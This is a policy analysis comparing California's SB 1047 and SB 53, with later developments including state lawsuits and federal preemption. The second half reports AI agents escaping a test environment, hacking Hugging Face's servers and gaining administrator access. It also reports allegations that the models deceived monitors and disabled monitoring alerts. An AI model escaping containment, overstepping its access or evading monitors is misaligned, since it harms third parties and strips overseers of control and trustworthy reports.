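The biggest change is who sets the safety standard. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives useful help with a biological weapon and that its safeguards stop only some of the attempts. SB 1047 would have barred the company from releasing the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable. If the company and the attorney general disagreed about whether the risk was unreasonable, a court could have decided, partly by comparing the company's precautions with its competitors'.

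Under SB 53, whether the company may release the model depends on what it has promised. It must publish a framework that describes how it measures dangerous capabilities, responds to them and decides whether to release a model. Releasing the model is a violation if the framework rules it out. If the framework allows the release, SB 53 does not prohibit it, but the company must publish summaries of its risk assessment and the results. The company may also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

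Leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but SB 53 lets the attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because the attorney general can fine a large developer for failing to produce a required document even if nobody was harmed. But a company that promises less has less to violate, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague frameworks.

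The fines are also small relative to revenue. A large developer by definition has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is less than 0.2 percent of that. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but neither law fines them for failing to do so.

SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, including the ordinary duty of reasonable care that Kohler and Klaus had pointed to. Someone harmed by a model could still sue for negligence and might use the company's published framework as evidence. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, where the legislature says that collective safety will depend partly on it.

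### Did the core survive?

There is a good case that much of SB 1047 returned. Safety plans, incident reports and a compute threshold of 10^26 operations are now law in California and will soon be in New York. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. After the veto, Dean Ball had advised safety groups to pursue the bill's ideas in smaller pieces, which is close to what happened. SB 53 also added duties that SB 1047 lacked, such as regularly sending the state summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally.

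Some policy researchers support starting with transparency laws like SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a "critical first step" that should produce evidence for later policies. They are not neutral, since one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic. But they also write that California needs to go beyond SB 53 by strengthening outside evaluation and making sure the government hears about serious incidents.

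The opposing view is that Wiener got a law by giving up the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a dangerous release. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047, called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to that bill in the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The Assembly committee's staff called SB 53 "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. Anthropic's endorsement also supports this view, since it said the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did. The company added that, without a law, competition could push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. If so, SB 53 may be more useful for preventing backsliding than for making companies safer.

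The biggest loss was in verification. Without SB 1047's audits, California's attorney general depends heavily on what companies and their employees reveal. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's requirement that companies show the attorney general an unredacted safety plan on request, although they must keep the redacted material for five years.

That makes the narrow whistleblower protection a more serious weakness. SB 53's new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee's staff noted that it excludes outside auditors and red-teamers, who are hired to attack a model to find its flaws. An engineer on a product team can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53. But if the engineer learns of a dangerous release that the company's framework allows, there may be no violation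 to report. The expert group had suggested covering this kind of danger. The trade groups, by contrast, argued that existing law was already sufficient and that one industry should not have special rules.

The second view is closer to the truth about what a company must do when it finds a serious danger. SB 1047 was mainly about when a developer must hold back, and neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act has a rule on that beyond the company's own promises. The first view is more accurate about what governments and the public can now learn.

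### How the forecasts turned out

Wiener tried again the following year, with most of the same sponsors, so the prediction that nobody would was wrong. It also left out Newsom, who had committed himself to considering a new proposal by appointing an expert group.

New York's legislature borrowed from SB 1047 despite the veto, including its ban on unreasonably risky releases, so the fear that no state would copy the bill was also wrong. But it was partly justified, because Hochul then modeled her amendments on SB 53, the milder California law. Had Newsom signed SB 1047, she would have had a stricter model to copy, or at least would have found it harder to present her changes as matching California. A state can also start from SB 53 and add to it, as Illinois did.

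Leicht's worry about compute thresholds has not come true so far. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations, and because they dropped SB 1047's $100 million cost test, computing power now matters more in deciding which models are covered. The trade groups' main objection to SB 53's scope was to its revenue threshold rather than its compute threshold.

His prediction of harder fights is more difficult to judge, because passing a law became easier but neither state managed to pass one as strong as SB 1047. The California Senate's final vote on SB 53 was almost the same as its 30 to 9 vote on SB 1047, and the governor signed SB 53. But Wiener had to give up audits, contractor protections and most of the fines, even though the bill was already much milder than SB 1047. In New York, the industry won further concessions after the legislature had voted.

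## What did the loss of SB 1047 cost, and did its opponents keep the upper hand?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, and it told the public on 21 July.

California's new law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original bill. Wiener is not a neutral judge, but the two bills do treat the attack differently.

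### Would OpenAI have had to report the attack?

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but SB 53 counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury, and the attack had no known casualties. Nothing suggests losses on the scale of a "catastrophic risk" either. Of the four kinds of incident listed in an analysis for the California Assembly, only a model's deception of its developer is seriously debatable here. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since alleged that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. But a model can escape from a test environment without deceiving the people who run it, and the state would also have had to show that the attack revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Boone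 reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, a later episode that may fit the deception category better.

The gap in SB 53 was deliberate. Late in the bill's passage, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm", according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on an online forum, also traces the death-or-injury condition to the late amendments. Without that condition, OpenAI might well have had to report its loss of control.

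Under SB 1047, a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm was enough, even if no one was hurt. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, one way this could happen was a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". Another was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech summarises it, which seems to describe a test environment that failed to contain the agents inside it.

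It is less clear that the attack increased the risk of harm on the scale that SB 1047 was meant to address. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the attack only revealed an existing danger, and that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure like a power grid. The state could have replied that hundreds of unsupervised agents with stolen credentials and internet access made a much larger disaster more likely while the attack lasted. The state's argument seems stronger, because SB 1047 also counted serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, whatever the target. But no court ever interpreted the bill, and it would have covered these models only if each had cost more than $100 million to train.

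If SB 1047 did apply, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the attack to the attorney general. This would have made little difference here, since OpenAI announced the attack anyway, but it could have mattered much more for incidents that OpenAI did not announce. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of those incidents may have been too minor to count under SB 1047, but the state would have had a legal right to hear about the serious ones as they happened.

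### Would SB 1047 have prevented it?

Requiring developers to report an attack does not stop it, and SB 1047's main provision for preventing harm would probably not have applied. The bill banned releasing or internally using an unreasonably risky model, except for training or evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating these models.

The bill's earlier duties would have applied during testing. But the shutdown requirement would have helped little here, because a company cannot stop an attack it has not noticed. Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI had "ignored or missed signs" of trouble in the weeks before.

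The protocol and the audits might have helped more. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. SB 1047's independent audits would have started in 2026. An auditor who found lax monitoring that spring could have prompted OpenAI to fix it before July. But the first audit might have come too late, or the auditor might have missed the problem, as OpenAI did.

SB 1047 would also have allowed larger fines. If OpenAI had broken the bill's rules and the violation had led to property damage or theft, the maximum fine would have been at least $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

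So Wiener has a good case that SB 1047 would have given the state more information, but a weaker case that it would have prevented the attack. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Those disclosures make it harder to blame the attack on one careless company, and they strengthen the argument for a reporting rule that covers all of the companies.

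### What California did next

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law that Constantin says the company once opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls. Chen (2026) also reported the request in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

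This would restore part of SB 1047, which imposed its first duties before training began. But OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That definition closely matches the Hugging Face attack but leaves out an agent that compromises its own developer's systems. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents have done this too, and gained administrator-level access to some of the company's systems. OpenAI has little to lose by supporting a rule that covers only the kind of incident that has already embarrassed it.

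The request also came only ten days before the end of the legislative session. In November, Ziosi and colleagues listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California had yet to achieve. They expected such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential.

In 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney took up the idea of independent assessment in SB 813. The original bill would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI systems at the developer's request, and certification would have given the developer some protection in lawsuits. Because certification would have been voluntary, the bill would mainly have rewarded careful companies. A developer with something to hide could have declined assessment, whereas SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory.

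On 18 September, Newsom used his own authority to order state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. SB 1047 would also have assigned work on safety rules to state bodies, namely its Board of Frontier Models and the Government Operations Agency. But a governor's order cannot give an agency powers that the legislature has not granted. Newsom's order does not recreate SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases or its audits, and a later governor can withdraw it.

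The strongest response came from Bonta, who sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing models the company knew to be dangerous. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

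The suit shows that California could act against a frontier developer without SB 1047. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. But suing under general laws is harder. Bonta has to persuade a court that careless testing is a public nuisance or an unfair business practice. Under SB 1047, he could have asked for a court order if the company had no safety plan or had ignored its plan.

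Bonta would also have had better evidence. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. SB 1047 would have let him see the full safety protocol and, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the unredacted audit report. The most concrete loss from the veto so far is that, after a serious accident, the state is in court trying to obtain the kind of information that SB 1047 would have required the company to prepare in advance and hand over on request.

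### Federal preemption

While California was adding to its rules, people in Washington were trying to remove them. Federal preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, could undo SB 53 and the RAISE Act even if they are popular in their own states. After the Senate dropped the proposed ban on state AI regulation in July 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order in December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and six months later states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

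The proposals in Congress then began to offer more in return:

- In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
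- In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with the heaviest duties for the largest developers.
- In September Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would override state AI laws.

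The Senate proposal is closer to SB 1047 than to the laws it would replace. SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, while the senators were discussing a general duty of care. A power to block releases would go further than SB 1047, which left the decision to the developer unless the attorney general went to court. The people who told Newsom in 2024 that AI safety should be regulated federally could now get a national standard, though possibly a much stricter one than they had in mind.

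Advocates have reasons to be wary of the exchange. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Congress could weaken a strong bill before passing it, as happened with SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and the law could still override the states. By mid-November Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported one, according to Barmann. The state laws therefore remain in place, and Illinois has added an audit requirement.

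### Money and elections

Anton Leicht thought that opponents of AI regulation were still organising in 2024, and that SB 1047 was therefore "the easiest that AI safety policy was ever going to get". Leicht expected organised opposition to make later fights harder. Supporters could no longer present safety rules as plain common sense, Leicht thought, because any politician who proposed one would now expect a fight.

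He was right that the opponents would organise. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against SB 1047, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November the group chose its first target, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leicht had described something very close to this, an organised opponent going after a prominent supporter of regulation by name. Such spending can discourage other legislators from writing similar bills, even if the target wins.

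Leicht did not foresee that the advocates would find rich backers of their own. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was less than a fifth of what Leading the Future had started with, but far more than the sponsors of SB 1047 could have offered anyone in 2024.

This money makes it harder to describe the conflict as a fight between the industry and its critics. Anthropic builds frontier models, has had escapes of its own and would have to obey the rules it is paying to promote. It may sincerely want those rules, and it may also benefit if they burden its rivals more. Advocates who depend on its money could find it hard to demand something the company opposes. OpenAI's position is also complicated, since it asked California for a stricter law a year after its president helped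 fund a group that opposes strict state laws.

Wiener's career is the clearest evidence that SB 1047 did not make its supporters unelectable. In November 2026 San Francisco voters elected him to Congress, where he will join a Democratic majority that "appears ready to comprehensively regulate" AI, Pho (2026) writes in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*. San Francisco is a very Democratic city and Wiener was well known there for his work on housing, so his victory is weak evidence of how voters elsewhere feel about AI. Pho also questions how much influence a first-term member will have.

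### Did every later fight become harder?

Leicht's forecast was more accurate about the content of the state laws than about their passage. In Congress, the main proposals to override those laws now include their own safety rules.

Leicht also worried that governments elsewhere would doubt whether California would enforce limits on its own companies, and might question the use of their own laws if California refused to cooperate. Bonta's lawsuit should ease that worry, although it depends on an elected attorney general who chose to sue, and no court has ruled on it yet.

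Leicht's forecast mainly failed to consider that the danger might become visible. He wrote mostly about coalitions, reputations and arguments, and he was often right about them. But the Hugging Face attack gave regulators a real case to investigate and within about a month led OpenAI to ask for a stricter law. Opponents could call the harms in SB 1047 imaginary in 2024, but by the end of 2026 OpenAI was defending itself in court over an attack by its own agents and no longer disputed that the problem existed.
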